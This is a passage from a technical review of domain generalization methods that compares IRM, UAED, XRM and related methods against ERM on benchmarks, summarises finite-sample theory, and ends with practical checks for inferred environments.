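Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced DomainBed in 2020 to compare methods under the same selection rules. According to Creager and colleagues, neither IRM nor any other invariant learner consistently beat ERM on DomainBed's image tasks. Many earlier improvements had therefore depended on how researchers chose the settings.

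Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026) write in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* that ERM still frequently outperforms methods based on causal invariance on realistic benchmarks. They explain that the available environments usually don't identify the invariant features, and that even a correct invariant predictor may discard information that would have helped in the deployment environment.

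It is less clear how far the finding applies to large pretrained models. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet and DistilBERT, and Matymov and colleagues used ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, all of which are small by 2026 standards. GEORGE had mixed results with features from a larger pretrained model, which suggests that better features do not help on every dataset.

### Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery

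UAED creates environments by transforming the training data. It reports some of the largest recent gains, but its comparisons give it an advantage. On Colored MNIST, the transformation changes the rate e at which colour disagrees with the label. A small network sets the parameters of a Beta distribution over e between 0 and 1, and training draws five values of e from it at a time.

Matymov and colleagues report 72.3% test accuracy for UAED with the IRM penalty, compared with 66.8% for ordinary IRM on the original environments (e = 0.1 and 0.2). IRM with hand-picked environments (e = 0.2 and 0.8) reached 72.2%. The environments found by UAED were therefore as useful as the hand-picked ones, although UAED had to be given a way to recolour the digits.

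The learned values of e averaged 0.354, so colour agrees with the label only 65% of the time, less often than shape does. Even ERM trained on such images should rely more on shape, so the improvement may come largely from the recolouring rather than the invariance penalty. Training ERM on the same recoloured images would separate the two effects, but the published comparison includes only ERM trained on the original ones.

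Removing the term that keeps the distribution close to its starting point lowered the average e to 0.198 and accuracy to 67.5%. This fits the concern that UAED's objective rewards easy environments, since a lower e makes colour a better predictor.

The gain on rotated digits is even larger, from 65.8% to 94.2%. But the IRM baseline was trained only on rotations of 0° and 90°, while UAED was trained almost evenly on all five test angles. The result shows the value of knowing the right transformations, but it provides little evidence about performance at angles missing from training.

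On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, UAED with GroupDRO reached 87.8% worst-group accuracy, compared with a published 86.0% for GroupDRO alone. With ResNet-18, both scored 78.0%. Matymov and colleagues used worst-group validation accuracy to decide when to stop training, so the method still used group labels for validation.

### When a few labelled target examples help

Kostin and colleagues study a user who has plenty of source data and a small sample of n labelled examples from the target environment, where the model will be used. The user draws on causal knowledge to list feature sets that might be invariant, and trains one linear predictor on each set with the source data. The user then chooses or combines the predictors using the n target examples.

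Whether this works depends on the margin Δ, the difference in target error between a candidate and the best one. With M candidates, it is enough for every inferior candidate to have a margin of at least about

log M / n

provided that there is enough source data and that the distribution of the inputs has not shifted too much. If the margins are smaller, no algorithm can reliably exploit the better candidate, even with unlimited source data.

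The required margin also depends on the selection method. With n target examples, ordinary cross-validation may need a margin proportional to 1/√n, while the procedure of Kostin and colleagues needs only one proportional to 1/n. For 100 examples, ignoring constants, these margins are 0.1 and 0.01.

In favourable cases, the number of target examples needed is proportional to the number of features d. Learning from the target alone takes about d/ε examples to come within ε of the best error. With 20 features and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 200 examples, compared with 20 in the favourable cases.

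Large shifts produce large performance margins between candidates, so invariance is most useful when the target differs greatly from the source. Under a mild shift, the candidates perform almost equally well, and an invariant predictor may lose information without any benefit. The theory assumes that the list contains a good candidate. Environment inference could supply candidates but cannot guarantee that one is good.

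### Detecting environments from the inputs

*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* tests whether the inputs carry information about the constructed environments. It measures mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. A set of environments passes if at least one input carries 0.05 nats of information about them (nats are the unit used with natural logarithms). The table shows the October 2026 results on four industrial datasets.

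| Dataset | Source of the environments | Most informative input | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scania | Clustering on a first model's errors | 0.396 | 0.000 |
| C-MAPSS | Recorded operating conditions | 0.501 | 0.007 |
| Gas Sensor | Recorded batches | 0.591 | 0.132 |
| MetroPT-3 | Clustering on the inputs | 0.626 | 0.469 |

All four datasets pass easily, but MetroPT-3 was almost certain to pass because its environments are clusters of the inputs. These environments also carry a lot of information about the label, which is a warning sign for an invariant learner. An ordinary model's predictions account for all of this information, but those predictions may rely on spurious inputs.

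The test can also reject good environments. The ideal division of Colored MNIST, by whether colour matches the label, would fail, as would the dates in the coloured digits example. The test would accept environments found by K-means, even though they led IRM to do worse than ERM in the predictive heterogeneity experiments.

The paper also varied the strength of its invariance penalty. On C-MAPSS, the prediction error was 111.5 with no penalty and 107.6 at the best setting, but each figure came from a single run. Five runs at that setting averaged 108.7, about the same as single runs with a penalty half or ten times as strong. The penalty seems to reduce the error by 2% to 3%, with no clear best strength. On MetroPT-3, where the environments were inferred, the results rose and fell as the penalty grew, and the paper warns against ranking the settings.

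### Comparisons on text and tabular data

Most comparisons on real data come from researchers proposing a rival method. On MultiNLI, without group labels, Pezeshki and colleagues report worst-group accuracies of 72.1% for XRM, 70.8% for BAM, 67.9% for ERM, 65.1% for JTT and 64.7% for EIIL. The best method gains about four points over ERM, far less than on Waterbirds. Huang and colleagues found the same pattern on SNLI, with a small gain for EDNIL and a small loss for EIIL.

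No method is best on both text datasets. On CivilComments, BAM scores highest at 79.3%, followed by XRM at 72.2% and ERM at 67.2%, while JTT scores only 51.0%.

Computing time also limits comparisons between methods. Learning to Split, another method that works without group labels, matched XRM's 72.1% on MultiNLI. But one run of it on Waterbirds, the smallest dataset, took Pezeshki and colleagues 20 hours, compared with 10 minutes for XRM, so they could not finish testing it on every dataset.

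Results on tabular data are less settled. EDNIL did well on census data, but the researchers had created the bias in it. When Lai and Wang repeated the experiments on house prices and land cover, where the shifts are natural, most of ZIN's advantage over ERM disappeared. None of these tests uses patient records or medical scans, although hospitals are one of the field's standard examples.

### Checks on inferred environments

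A user without environment labels can still catch some failures before relying on a division of the data.

1. **Compare the label proportions.** If one part contains far more of one class than the other, the division may follow the label and make every feature look unstable.
2. **Measure each feature's relation to the label in each part.** This shows which features the invariant learner will tend to discard. Someone who knows the data can then judge whether those features ought to be unreliable. A high diversity score cannot replace that judgement.
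3. **Repeat the inference.** Change the random seed and the training time of the reference model, then check how often two examples that shared an environment still do. Large changes mean that the final model depends on an arbitrary choice.
4. **Run control experiments.** Train once with random parts of the same sizes, and once with the inferred parts weighted equally but no invariance penalty. In EIIL's census experiment, the weighting alone produced most of the gain.

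The most informative check is to compare ERM and the invariant model on a small labelled sample from the place where the model will be used. Only the examples on which they disagree affect the comparison. If the invariant model alone is right on 35% of the examples and ERM alone on 5%, about 13 labelled examples are enough for the expected difference in accuracy to reach two standard errors. If these shares are 10% and 5%, about 230 are needed.
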